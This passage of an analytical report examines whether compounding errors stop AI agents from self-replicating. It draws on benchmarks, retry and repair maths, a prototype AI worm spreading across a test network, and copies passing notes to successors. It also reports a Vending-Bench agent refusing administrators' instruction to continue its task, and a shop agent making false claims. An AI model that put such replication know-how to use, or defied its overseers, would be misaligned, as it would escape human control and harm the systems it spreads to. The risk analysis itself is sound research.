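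The rest probably comes from the length and content of the chain. If an agent finishes a 30-step chain half the time, the p^n model implies that it completes 97.7% of steps and would finish a 100-step chain only 10% of the time. An agent that finishes the 30-step chain 90% of the time would finish the 100-step chain 70% of the time. The same agent can therefore look dangerous on a short test and harmless on a long one, even if the steps in the long test are no harder.

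A similar calculation helps to reconcile the Fudan results with Anthropic's. A model with 14 billion parameters copied itself in the Fudan tests in early 2025, but it succeeded in only one of ten trials, each on a single machine. Newer models of up to 30 billion parameters could not reliably complete Anthropic's longer sequence in October 2026. If the Fudan model had to make eight copies in a row, with one failure ending the run, its 10% success rate per copy would give it one chance in a hundred million. Even at 70% per copy, the rate of the best large model in the comparison by size, it would finish 6% of the time. To match GLM-5.2's four successes in five trials, an agent would need a success rate of about 97% per machine.

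The assumption that one failure ends the run is strict, because an agent that fails on one machine can often go on to another. GLM-5.2 still reached seven of the eight machines in its least successful trial. That trial counts as a failure under that assumption, but it would have been nearly as bad as the others for anyone trying to stop the spread.

### The levels of the SOCK benchmark

In *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) tried to make such results comparable. They rank replication from 0 to 5, beginning with copying a file and rising through starting a new process, copying to a neighbouring container and reaching remote machines. A second scale of 0 to 5 measures persistence, from a copy that ends with its parent process to one embedded in a computer's hardware.

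Their five tasks only go up to level 2 on each scale. Eight models passed 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task, or 65%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 passed all five tasks, while GPT-5 and the three Claude models passed only two each. GPT-5 can very likely copy files and start programs, so some of the failures may be due to refusals or misunderstood instructions. Raizada and colleagues do not break the failures down by cause.

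The benchmark's definition of self-replication requires a functioning, running copy, but its tasks are less demanding. In the most advanced replication task, the agent must copy its code or program file into a neighbouring container and report the copy's location. It does not have to start the copy. It also could not have copied its weights, because the containers have about one gigabyte of disk space by default.

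SOCK tests components separately, but its results are also evidence of how failures are distributed across models. If each model had a 65% chance of passing each task, regardless of how it did on the others, about 12% of models would pass all five. Three of the eight (38%) did. Eight models are too few to estimate a rate, but success clearly clustered in some of them. A model that passes one task is more likely than average to pass the others, so multiplying average scores from a mixed group of models would understate what the best ones can do.

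### What a component score leaves out

An agent's chance of finishing a chain of steps is the product of its chances of completing each step, given that it completed all the earlier ones. This formula is exact even when the steps affect each other. A component test instead measures the agent's chance of completing a later step from a starting point that a researcher has prepared.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes a prototype of an AI-driven worm. The agent found a weakness in about 80% of cases, exploited what it had found in about 53% and then replicated in 88%. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 37% for the whole attack, which is correct if each rate covers only cases that passed the previous stage. Most of the loss comes from the exploitation stage, since the total would rise only to 53% if the other two stages always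 succeeded. The replication rate also overstates the agent's ability, because the researchers had supplied ready-made tools for replicating.

Multiplying the success rates of individual steps can give a badly wrong estimate of an agent's chance of completing the whole chain if researchers tested each step from a clean start. Suppose an agent completes each of five steps 95% of the time when someone else has prepared the machine. Multiplying those rates gives a 77% chance of finishing the chain. If the agent's success rate falls to 80% on the four steps where it has to continue from its own earlier work, its chance of finishing is only 39%.

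The agent's own work is a worse starting point because the agent may have installed the wrong version of a program, left half-finished files behind, or used up disk space that a later step needs. Component tests remove these problems. In SOCK, the model keeps no memory from one task to the next and attempts every task even if it failed the previous one. Kinniment and colleagues wrote instructions for a human to prepare each task, for example by providing a new cloud account with the right permissions.

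### Faults that pass unnoticed

A step can look complete but contain a fault that ruins a later one. The Claude agent, for example, successfully saved its restart script, and a component test that checked only whether a scheduled script existed would have passed it. But the script contained a wrong location, which would matter only after a crash, when the agent would no longer be running to fix it.

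Even a small share of hidden faults can greatly reduce an agent's chance of completing a chain of steps. If an agent passes 95% of steps but one pass in ten hides a fault that will later stop it, its real success rate per step is 85.5%. Over five steps, it finishes 46% of the time instead of 77%. A test of the final result catches these faults if it checks the right thing. Pan and colleagues sent requests to the finished copy, which showed that it was running. To find out whether the copy could replicate, they would have had to ask it to make another.

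Some faults come from lost information rather than a faulty action. In the deception task, the agent's instructions mentioned the student's university, but the subagent never received this fact. Such losses can occur in any chain that needs several subagents or exceeds the length of text a model can take in. They are rarely possible in a component test, because its instructions contain everything the agent needs and the task ends before the record gets long. Raizada and colleagues expect the problem to get worse with each generation of copies, since copies have to communicate and coordinate, but their own tasks stop after one generation.

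### Steps and hints that the researchers supply

Splitting a chain into tasks also does some of the agent's planning for it. For example, Kinniment and colleagues asked agents to install a particular language model on a particular cloud service, in a named region, and confirm that it could produce text. An agent given these instructions does not have to work out that it needs a server, which provider to use, which model will fit on the server or how to tell when it is finished. An agent that can do each task when asked but does not know what to do next will fail the chain even though it passes every component test.

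Researchers also give hints through the harness. While developing theirs, Kinniment and colleagues added instructions to correct recurring mistakes. GPT-4 repeatedly failed to display results it needed to read, for example, so they told it to print them. Such changes make a test fairer, since anyone deploying an agent could make them too. But a harness developed on the same kind of task as the test may not help the agent with obstacles its designers did not anticipate.

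Tests leave out some steps. SOCK omits buying computing power because it would be complicated to simulate. Anthropic removed the need to break in, and Air and colleagues planted security flaws in their target machines, as Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) explains. Researchers have good reasons to do this, including safety, but even a perfect score on every tested part leaves the missing steps untested. If one of those is the hardest in the chain, the agent's real chance of replicating depends mostly on a success rate that nobody has measured.

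### One name for different chains

Many of the disagreements come from what researchers count as replication. The table compares the starting conditions and success criteria of the main tests.

| Test | What the agent received | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues | Account details for most tasks | Each of twelve separate tasks | Only the easiest tasks completed |
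| Pan and colleagues | Access to a target machine | A running copy of its own model and harness | 11 of 32 agents succeeded at least once |
| Raizada and colleagues | A small container and, for one task, a neighbouring one | Copied code, or a process that keeps running | 26 of 40 model-task pairs passed |
| Anthropic, as described by Tom's Hardware | An open network and a model hosted elsewhere | A small model running on each of eight machines | GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials |

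The tests with the highest success rates are not always the least demanding. Pan and colleagues at Fudan required agents to move their own weights but not, in the basic test, to keep going across a network. The requirements for GLM-5.2 were the reverse. By the Fudan definition, GLM-5.2 did not replicate, because it installed a different and weaker model. By the standard of SOCK's fifth task, copying the files would have been enough.

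Zhang and colleagues used a chain that begins earlier but covers less of the replication process. Its first two milestones are analysing the objective and deciding to replicate, and its last is checking that the new replica has solved the original problem. In between, the agent uses computing resources it already controls. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication in almost the same words and adds a scenario in which an automated process keeps shutting services down to free up resources. The added scenario tests persistence, but the agent still doesn't have to find or pay for a machine.

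### When the whole is easier than the parts

Multiplying component scores can also make replication look harder than it is. A component test usually requires a particular result, but an agent attempting the whole chain can take another route. For example, an agent that failed a test of transferring a very large file could still replicate by downloading the weights, as some of Air and colleagues' agents did.

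An end-to-end run also gives the agent time to deal with problems. Pan and colleagues saw agents search for missing information and stop programs that conflicted with the copy. They also tested the agents on machines with incomplete software, restricted network access or too little disk space, and some attempts again succeeded. But this persistence is also risky. In one failed trial of the 2024 study, the agent stopped its own process by mistake, much as the Claude agent would have done in 2023 if its harness had not been a dummy.

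The evidence therefore supports the first two premises of the argument from compounding errors, that the chain is long and that steps can fail, at least for weaker models. It gives less support to the claim that failures are independent and permanent. The smaller models in Anthropic's test apparently lacked an ability that affects the whole chain, and a model with that ability completed nearly all of it. Gaining such an ability can turn many failures into successes at once, so component scores may give little warning before agents begin to pass end-to-end tests.

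## What retrying does to the odds

The fifth premise of the argument from compounding errors is that a failed attempt is final. This is false whenever an agent can retry, meaning start a step or the whole chain again. Retrying is different from repairing a mistake within the same run, which an agent may also be able to do.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent with a 30% chance per attempt has a 51% chance of succeeding within two attempts, 83% within five and 97% within ten.

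### Retrying a stage or restarting the chain

An agent that must complete four stages in a row, with a 30% chance of success at each, has a 0.8% chance (0.3^4) of finishing in a single pass. If it can try each stage up to ten times and always recognises a failure, its chance of getting through each stage rises to 97.2%, and its chance of finishing all four rises to 89%.

Ten attempts help much less if every failure sends the agent back to the first stage. Ten passes through the whole chain give it only an 8% chance of finishing, and it would need 274 passes to reach 89%. An agent that keeps its progress needs 3.3 attempts per stage on average, or about 13 for the chain, while one that always starts again needs about 175 attempts at individual stages. With eight stages, the averages are 27 and about 21,800. The number of attempts grows in proportion to the length of the chain if the agent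 keeps its progress, and exponentially if it starts again.

An agent that fails partway through replicating can keep some of its progress. For example, copied weights stay on a machine even if the model fails to start. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a working copy in 9 of the 47 runs in which it did not refuse, or 19%. If the agent could try each recorded stage three times at the measured rates, it would succeed 84% of the time, compared with 47% for three attempts at the whole chain. These figures are optimistic because they assume that failures are independent and that the agent notices every one. But Air and colleagues attribute most of the late failures to file transfers that ran out of time and records that exceeded the model's text limit, rather than to a lack of ability, so a fresh attempt might avoid them.

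Correcting errors at every step can make a very long chain feasible. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs. They used 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, and their system made every move correctly. For each move, it asked the model repeatedly, discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and made a move once the model had proposed it three more times than any other.

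If a model is right 99% of the time on each step, asking it repeatedly until one answer leads by three votes cuts the error rate to about one in a million, even if all its wrong answers agree. This would raise the chance of finishing a 100-step chain from 37% to 99.99%. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the computation needed rises slightly faster than the number of steps if the system votes on every step, but exponentially with the number of steps between votes.

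The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the researchers supplied the strategy, each move had one correct answer, and a wrong vote didn't change the board. By contrast, an agent installing software changes the machine with every attempt.

### What the agent needs in order to retry

The retry formula applies only if the agent can tell failure from success, can return to a usable state, has enough resources for the attempts, and doesn't fail each time for the same reason.

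Researchers usually provide a usable state to retry from. Pan and colleagues reset the environment before each of their ten trials, whereas an agent on its own would have to clear away half-copied files or find another machine. Some failures also leave the agent with no usable state to return to.

In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) ran 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks that involved operating online services. Each model solved between 85% and 92% of the tasks at least once, but the share it solved all five times ranged from 42% to 86%. Retries would therefore hide most of the difference between a reliable model and an unreliable one. However, Wan and colleagues warn that an agent whose actions have lasting effects "does not get free retries".

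Many retries take very little time or money. The harness described in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) automatically repeats a request to the model after a temporary fault, waiting between half a second and about 32 seconds. It never repeats a request that failed because of a rejected login or a malformed message, since the same request would presumably fail again. Whole attempts at replication are also cheap. Air and colleagues' smaller models ran on a single GPU that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and a replication took up to an hour, so the computing for ten attempts would cost at most about $20.

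### Failures with a shared cause

Retrying cannot help with a task that is beyond the agent. Suppose that 40% of targets are impossible for a model, and that it has a 50% chance per attempt on the others. Its average success rate on a first attempt is 30%, the same as if every target had a 30% chance, but the results of retrying are very different:

| Attempts per target | Every target has a 30% chance | 60% of targets have a 50% chance, the rest none |
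|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% |
| 5 | 83% | 58% |
| 10 | 97% | 59.9% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 60% |

The failures in the last column are correlated, so one failure makes another more likely. The chance that the target is an impossible one is 57% after one failed attempt and 96% after five.

Agents' results often look more like the last column. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks, solved 10 in every run and solved the other 35 in only some runs. Its success rate averaged 19.5%. If every task had offered the same 19.5% chance of success, the agent would have solved 82% of the tasks at least once in eight runs, but it solved only 35%.

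One of Air and colleagues' models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, may have had the same problem. It took control of the target machine in nine runs but never found the model files. An agent with a 30% chance of finding them in each run would fail nine times in a row only 4% of the time.

The 60% ceiling applies to an agent that keeps trying the same target. If it can move to a new target after each failure, each attempt again has a 30% chance of success, and the agent has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. An agent trying to replicate can often switch targets, because any suitable machine will usually do. But switching doesn't help an agent that lacks a skill every target requires, such as setting up the software that serves the model.

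Changing the agent can also help. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), four runs of the same agent on a task usually had the same outcome, but the outcome often changed when a different candidate version of the agent tried it.

Agents do not always vary their approach after a failure. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that one model took exactly the same action at least three times in a row in 12.4% of runs, and another in 28.9%. Seeing an action fail can make a small model more likely to repeat it. In one test from *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), researchers scored a set of candidate actions, and within that set a model with 360 million parameters gave the failed action a probability of 9% before the failure and 86% afterwards. Models able to run a replication chain are much larger, so this effect may be weaker in them.

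A record of the failed attempt helps only if the agent draws the right lesson from it. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) restored a puzzle to its starting position after agents failed, then gave them different kinds of information about the first attempt. The same failure recurred in 43 of 54 retries. In earlier tests, agents wrote 24 summaries of what had gone wrong, and none identified the cause, which was that they had used up all the free holes on the board.

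Agents stuck in a loop may still be able to act differently. When *CANDID* (2026) sampled four possible next actions from agents that were repeating themselves, all four were different in 47.7% of cases and identical in only 8.4%. A harness that detects loops and prompts agents for alternatives could therefore make retries more useful, although the alternatives may not be better.

### Hundreds or thousands of attempts

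*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) studied coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once, over up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model also solved more bugs than one attempt by GPT-4o, for less than a third of the price.

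These gains are large but much smaller than the retry formula predicts from the average success rate. On a set of competitive programming problems, Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. If each attempt had a 0.02% chance of success on every problem, coverage would have reached 86%. The Pythia models, which Brown and colleagues suspected had seen less code in training, solved none of these problems in 10,000 attempts.

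Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. On any single problem a model can solve, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, in line with the formula. Across a set of problems, however, the average failure rate often falls much more slowly, as a power law, because the easy problems are soon solved and the average then depends on a few problems with tiny chances of success.

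For instance, if problems' chances of success per attempt are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), or 9% after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred. If every problem instead had a 50% chance, the failure rate after ten attempts would be 0.1%. More generally, if the number of problems with a success chance near p is proportional to p^(b − 1) when p is small, the average failure rate eventually falls in proportion to k^(−b). With b = 0.3, halving the failure rate then takes about ten times as many attempts.

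Success improves slowly across the set of problems, but retries can work quickly on an individual problem. An agent with a 5% chance per attempt at a particular chain has a 92% chance of completing it within 50 attempts.

In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) show that extending a power law from a few attempts often predicts later success badly, and that estimating how difficulty varies across problems works better. Their method assumes that attempts are independent and have a fixed chance of success, so it doesn't cover agents that use feedback from earlier failures. Those agents might do better on later attempts if they learn from the feedback, or worse if they imitate their mistakes.

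Training that makes a model more reliable can reduce how much it gains from retrying. In one experiment in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), training with rewards for correct answers raised first-attempt success from 26.1% to 42.5%, but success within 256 attempts fell, presumably because the attempts had become more alike. In a later comparison in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), success within 256 attempts was only slightly lower for a trained model (66.8%) than for the same model before training (68.3%). A hybrid that used some of the trained model's decisions reached 72.5%, so the loss of variety may be avoidable.

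### Telling success from failure

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, but an agent benefits only if it knows which one. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, a computer could automatically check programs and formal proofs, but not answers to mathematical word problems. On one set of word problems, the chance that Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced a correct answer at least once rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. When the researchers chose an answer by majority vote or with a second model that scored the solutions, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

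An agent that mistakes a failure for a success stops retrying and carries the fault into the next stage. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the agent notices a failure with probability d and has unlimited attempts, its chance of actually completing a stage is p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured d in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* They tested ten agents on tasks done by typing commands into a computer. The agents almost always checked their finished solutions, but they detected only 61% of the wrong ones. At that rate, the agent in the four-stage example would complete each stage 53% of the time and the whole chain 8% of the time, instead of 89%. If it detected 95% of its failures, it would complete the chain 60% of the time, with the same limit of ten attempts per stage.

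The agents' checks were much better evidence of failure than of success. Solutions were wrong 93% of the time when a check reported an error, but right only 52% of the time when it found none. An agent that retries after every reported error will therefore waste few attempts, but it will often stop with a wrong solution.

More attempts cannot make up for a check that accepts wrong answers. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), models wrote programs until one passed a basic set of tests, and that program was then tested more thoroughly. Weaker models more often produced programs that passed only the basic tests. Even with unlimited attempts, some could not match a single attempt by a stronger model. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because the problems that took longest to pass were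 also the most likely to yield a false success.

Asking another language model to judge the result may not help either. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents operating simulated personal apps. When agents that explicitly signalled completion failed, they had reported success 75.8% of the time. Language models that read the full record did little better than chance at telling successes from failures.

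### Which replication steps check themselves

Several steps in replication have a simple test that does not rely on the agent's judgement, but the test can miss problems that are hidden or appear later.

| Step | Quick sign of success | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | The file matches the original | Someone has noticed the transfer |
| Getting a machine | The agent can run commands on it | The provider has flagged the account |
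| Starting the model | It answers a request | It may crash under longer use |
| Starting the harness | The copy completes a small task | The copy may be unable to make another |
| Earning money | A payment arrives | The bank may later reverse it |
| Staying unnoticed | None | Someone may already be investigating |

Starting the model is the clearest case, because a copied model either answers or does not, but the agent still has to run the right test. When Air and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 install a copy of Qwen3.5, Claude started the copy's server in 26 runs, but the copy answered requests in only 6 of them. An agent that checked only whether the server had started would have accepted the other 20 runs as successes. If it sent the copy a question, it could detect the failure within moments and try again.

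Retrying a payment that seems to have failed can mean paying twice. In a case from *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 had to send $200 to each of eight people. The first payment went through but returned the same error as a failed payment. In one run, the agent checked its past payments and carried on with the other seven. In another, it paid the first person again, which emptied the account, and charged the last payment to the user's card. An agent renting servers could waste money in the same way.

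An agent that looks up the result before retrying can still repeat a completed action, because the action may take time to appear in the system's records, as *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out. Some services avoid double payments by letting the customer attach a unique key to each request, so repeating a request with the same key has no further effect.

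Failures are hardest to retry when the people who detect them don't reveal them. A cloud provider might flag an account as suspicious but leave it open while staff investigate. The agent's commands would keep working, so it would see no reason to change its method, and might open more accounts the same way and put copies of itself on them. If the provider closed them all a week later, the agent would learn of the first failure only after repeating it many times, and might still not know what had made the provider suspicious.

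## Whether agents notice and repair their own mistakes

The fourth premise of the argument from compounding errors is that agents do not correct their own mistakes within a run. An agent that corrects a mistake finds out what went wrong and fixes it without starting over, so it keeps the work it has already done. For example, if a copied model will not start because one file is missing, the agent can add the file instead of retrying the whole installation.

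An agent corrects a mistake by noticing that something is wrong, diagnosing the cause, making a repair, and confirming that the repair worked. The Claude agent that wrote a faulty restart script in 2023 never noticed the fault. Other agents notice a problem but choose a harmful remedy. *AI se umí zduplikovat!* ("AI can duplicate itself!"), an article on the Czech news site Živě.cz, describes one of Fudan University's 2024 replication trials, in which an agent judged that its method was not working properly on the computer, tried to fix this with a restart, and shut itself down.

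### How repairs change the odds

Suppose an agent makes an error at each step with probability e and repairs a share r of its errors before they do any harm. Each step then leaves an unrepaired error with probability e(1 − r), and the agent completes n steps without one with probability (1 − e(1 − r))^n. If 1% of steps go wrong and the agent repairs 90% of those errors, it completes 100 steps 90% of the time, compared with 37% without repair.

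Repairs matter even more in longer chains. Over 1,000 steps, the same agent finishes 37% of the time, while an agent that repairs nothing finishes about once in 23,000 attempts. An agent that repairs a share r of its errors can complete a chain about 1/(1 − r) times as long with the same chance of success, or about ten times as long if it repairs 90% of them.

An agent repairs an error only if it gets through all four stages. If it succeeds at each stage 90% of the time, it repairs only 66% of its errors. To repair 90%, it needs a success rate of about 97% at every stage.

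An agent can also spoil a correct step while trying to improve it. If this happens with probability f, the chance that a step ends up wrong becomes e(1 − r) + (1 − e)f. Correct steps far outnumber wrong ones, so even a small f can cancel the benefit of the repairs. The table shows this for an agent that gets 1% of steps wrong.

| Errors repaired | Good steps spoiled | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
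|---|---|---|
| None | None | 37% |
| 66% | None | 71% |
| 90% | None | 90% |
| 90% | 1 in 200 | 55% |
| 90% | 1 in 110 | 37% |

In the last row, the agent fixes nine out of ten errors but does no better than if it had never checked its work.

### Checking an answer without new evidence

Early language models spoiled good work when they reviewed it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, look for problems in the answer, and then answer again, with no outside information about whether they had been right. They call this intrinsic self-correction.

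Accuracy fell for every model. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4 went from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89% after a second. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, a single review cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in that test often look relevant, and that asking the model to find problems pushes it towards choosing one of them. Rewording the request did not help.

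GPT-4 answered 200 of the mathematics problems, and its score fell from 191 right answers to 183 after the first review. It must therefore have changed at least eight right answers, about 4% of them, to wrong ones. An agent that ruined correct steps at that rate would finish a 100-step chain only about 1% of the time, even if it repaired all its original errors.

Earlier studies had found that self-correction improved results. Huang and colleagues traced some of those gains to researchers using the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues also used the correct answers this way, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%, whereas it had fallen without them. Part of this gain came from simple elimination, since a model that learns its multiple-choice answer is wrong has one fewer option to choose from. But the contrast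 supports their main conclusion that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct, which is a failure at noticing, one of the four stages.

Huang and colleagues tested whether copies of a model catch one another's mistakes by having three instances of GPT-3.5 criticise each other's solutions to the mathematics problems. After two rounds of debate, which took nine responses, accuracy was 83%, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote among nine independent responses. This result favours retrying over self-correction when nobody supplies new evidence.

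These results are a poor guide to present agents for two reasons. First, the models are old, and Sinha and colleagues found that newer reasoning models are much less affected by their own earlier mistakes. Second, the experiment withheld the kind of feedback agents constantly get. For example, an agent installing a program can run it, and an error message will often show exactly which part is missing.

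### Errors that the computer reports

An agent that gets an error message knows that something went wrong, and the message sometimes contains most of the diagnosis. The agent still has to find a repair, but it can tell that it needs one without judging its own reasoning.

Progress on CORE-Bench suggests that agents have become much better at reproducing published research. In each task, the agent receives the code and data behind a paper, reruns everything and checks whether it gets the same results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. Research code often fails on a new machine until someone finds the right versions of the programs it depends on. An agent that reliably reruns such code must either avoid these faults or repair them, and the score does not distinguish between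 the two.

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) contrasts AI agents with conventional malware, which cannot work out how to use a device its developers did not plan for. Even a small model could install a language model on most of the hardware in the paper's tests, but small models still made mistakes when they combined the steps of replication. An agent that can fix a faulty installation may still not notice that it left out a step, because no program reports an error for a step that never started.

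Luo and colleagues measured the 61% detection rate on finished solutions rather than single steps, but it gives a rough idea of how much unnoticed errors lower an agent's chance of finishing a task. If an agent with a 1% error rate per step noticed 61% of its errors and repaired all of those perfectly, it would finish a 100-step chain 68% of the time. Better diagnosis and repair could not raise that figure, because every error the agent notices is already repaired.

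### A harness that forces a change of plan

A harness can also do part of the checking. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested this on replication in June, in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They built the worm prototype that Clark described, which spreads from machine to machine by having a language model plan each attack. They used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre GPU.

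Models of this size have weaknesses that should make errors compound quickly. Guan and colleagues found that the models retried failed approaches, forgot information they had found earlier, and wrote faulty code. When the researchers gave a model a single set of instructions and let it use its tools freely, it soon filled its text limit with unimportant output and lost track of the goal.

They instead built a harness that divides the work into phases. A program checks that the agent has achieved the current objective before letting it move to the next phase, so the agent cannot proceed on a false belief that it has succeeded. Within a phase, the harness prompts the model separately to produce a plan, compare it with the record of failed attempts, choose an action, summarise the outcome and judge whether the agent is making progress. After several steps without progress, the harness makes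 the agent drop its current idea and try another. If the agent still makes no progress, it moves on to a different machine.

With this design, the agent can correct its course even when the model would not have done so on its own. Guan and colleagues say the harness enforces its limits without relying on the model to recognise unproductive behaviour. The conclusion that language models cannot judge their own work therefore does not apply directly to agents, because ordinary software in the harness can do some of the checking.

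Guan and colleagues ran the worm 15 times without human intervention, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's computers. On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 machines and launched working copies of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The copies made further copies, for an average of about five generations and a maximum of seven. In a summary of the work, Guan and colleagues say the worm took about five days to reach half the network, much longer than a conventional worm, because each target required hundreds of requests to the model.

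The agent identified a machine's actual weakness in 82% of attempts but gained full control in only 44%. In about two-thirds of the failures to gain control, it had chosen a suitable approach but made a mistake carrying it out, such as a syntax error or a wrong setting. In another quarter, it had recognised the type of weakness but could not find where on the machine it was. Guan and colleagues conclude that imprecision limited the agents more than poor strategy did.

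Changing the plan is unlikely to fix errors of this kind, because the plan was right. A harness that discards an approach after repeated failures may discard the correct one. The agent needs to write better code or get help with the details. When copying itself without help, the agent consistently made errors in setting up the software that the new copy needed, so Guan and colleagues gave it purpose-built tools for packaging, installing and starting the copy. With these tools, it replicated on 88% of the machines it had taken over. The model stepped in when a tool failed, for example because of missing permissions or an incompatible program.

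A similar change made agents more reliable in biology. Luebbert, who wrote about the work for Anthropic, tested research agents on retrieving genetic sequences from a virus database. Even the strongest models were not consistently accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. Their accuracy rose to nearly 100% once Luebbert's team gave them a program for the task. In both cases, people removed a source of errors in advance, so the agents had less to repair. An unsupervised agent could use such tools too, but it would still depend on its own skill wherever they did not work.

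The worm's 62% spread also reflects retries. The copies shared what they learned, and when one failed on a machine, another could try again with fresh reasoning. If 44% of attempts gained control and 88% of those led to a copy, about 39% of attempts succeeded overall. At that rate, four independent attempts per machine would have reached 86% of the network. The worm fell well short of that even though the difficult machines accumulated many failed attempts, so some failures must have had causes that neither a new plan nor a new copy could remove within a week.

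Conditions on the network were favourable to the agents. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none ran defensive software. In the main runs, copies also used language models on shared GPUs that the researchers had provided, so they did not have to install a model. When the researchers tested that step separately, the agent set up both its model and a new copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). This test is closer to what a copy would have to do to survive after defenders shut down the machines that supply its model.

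### Notes left for later copies

An agent that works out how to fix a problem usually loses that knowledge when the run ends, because the model's weights stay the same. The next copy may have to solve the problem again. Written notes can prevent this, and Anthropic tested how much they help in its October 2026 work on replication. According to Digital Trends, instances of Qwen3.5-9B read notes left by their predecessors, and their success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation.

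The failure rate fell from 55% to 16%, so by the fifth generation the notes had prevented about 70% of the original failures. The effect on a longer chain would be much larger. An agent that had to succeed eight times in a row would manage it about once in 600 attempts at the initial failure rate and about once in four at the later one. This calculation includes no improvement in the model itself.

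Notes help mainly with diagnosis and repair. A copy that reads that a certain program fails on a certain device, and what fixed it, can skip the search for a cause. This weakens the argument from compounding errors, but a risk assessor who saw only the first generation would have missed the effect and measured 45%.

The result may not extend to less familiar conditions. Notes are most useful when later copies meet the same problems as earlier ones, and may be irrelevant or misleading to a copy that reaches a different kind of device. They can also spread mistakes, because if a copy wrongly records that a setup works, its successors may repeat the fault with more confidence than if they had no notes. LongPuzzleBench showed how easily this could happen, since none of its agents' summaries identified why they had failed. The agents in Anthropic's experiment must have written better notes, at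 least on average, or had clearer evidence of what had worked.

Copies from different lines of descent can share such knowledge. Digital Trends compares the experiment to the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents left notes for one another.

### Running a business for weeks or a year

Installing software takes minutes or hours, but to persist, an agent would have to manage money, suppliers and its own plans for months. The closest evidence comes from agents that run small shops. Their errors are harder to correct than installation errors, because a bad decision may look reasonable for days and setting a price too low doesn't trigger an error message.

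Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, created a simulation called Vending-Bench in which an agent runs a vending machine business. In one early run, described in CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, a Claude agent went ten days without a sale and decided to close the business. When it noticed that its account was still being charged a $2 fee, it treated the charge as theft and drafted an urgent report to the FBI's cybercrime division. The administrators told it to continue its mission, but it refused and declared the business dead.

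The agent in that run noticed that something was wrong but misdiagnosed it, because it never considered that the business might still be open. Every later action followed from that mistake. If it had read one small charge correctly, it could have resumed trading. The episode also shows that a long run can end without any technical fault. The agent could still send messages and use its tools, but it had settled on a course that made further work pointless.

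Anthropic and Andon Labs then tried the same thing with a real shop. In Project Vend, which Anthropic described in June 2025, Claude ran an automated store in the company's office for about a month. Anthropic has continued the experiment in several of its offices. Employees ask the agent, called Claudius, for products and negotiate prices with it, and it finds suppliers and places orders.

Claudius lost a lot of money. One employee got $200 from it by saying it had promised a discount, and CBS News reports that such tricks often worked in the early days. These tricks exploited the agent's inability to check false claims about its own past. Claudius also made false claims. When an employee asked about an order, it told them to come and find it on the eighth floor, where it would be wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

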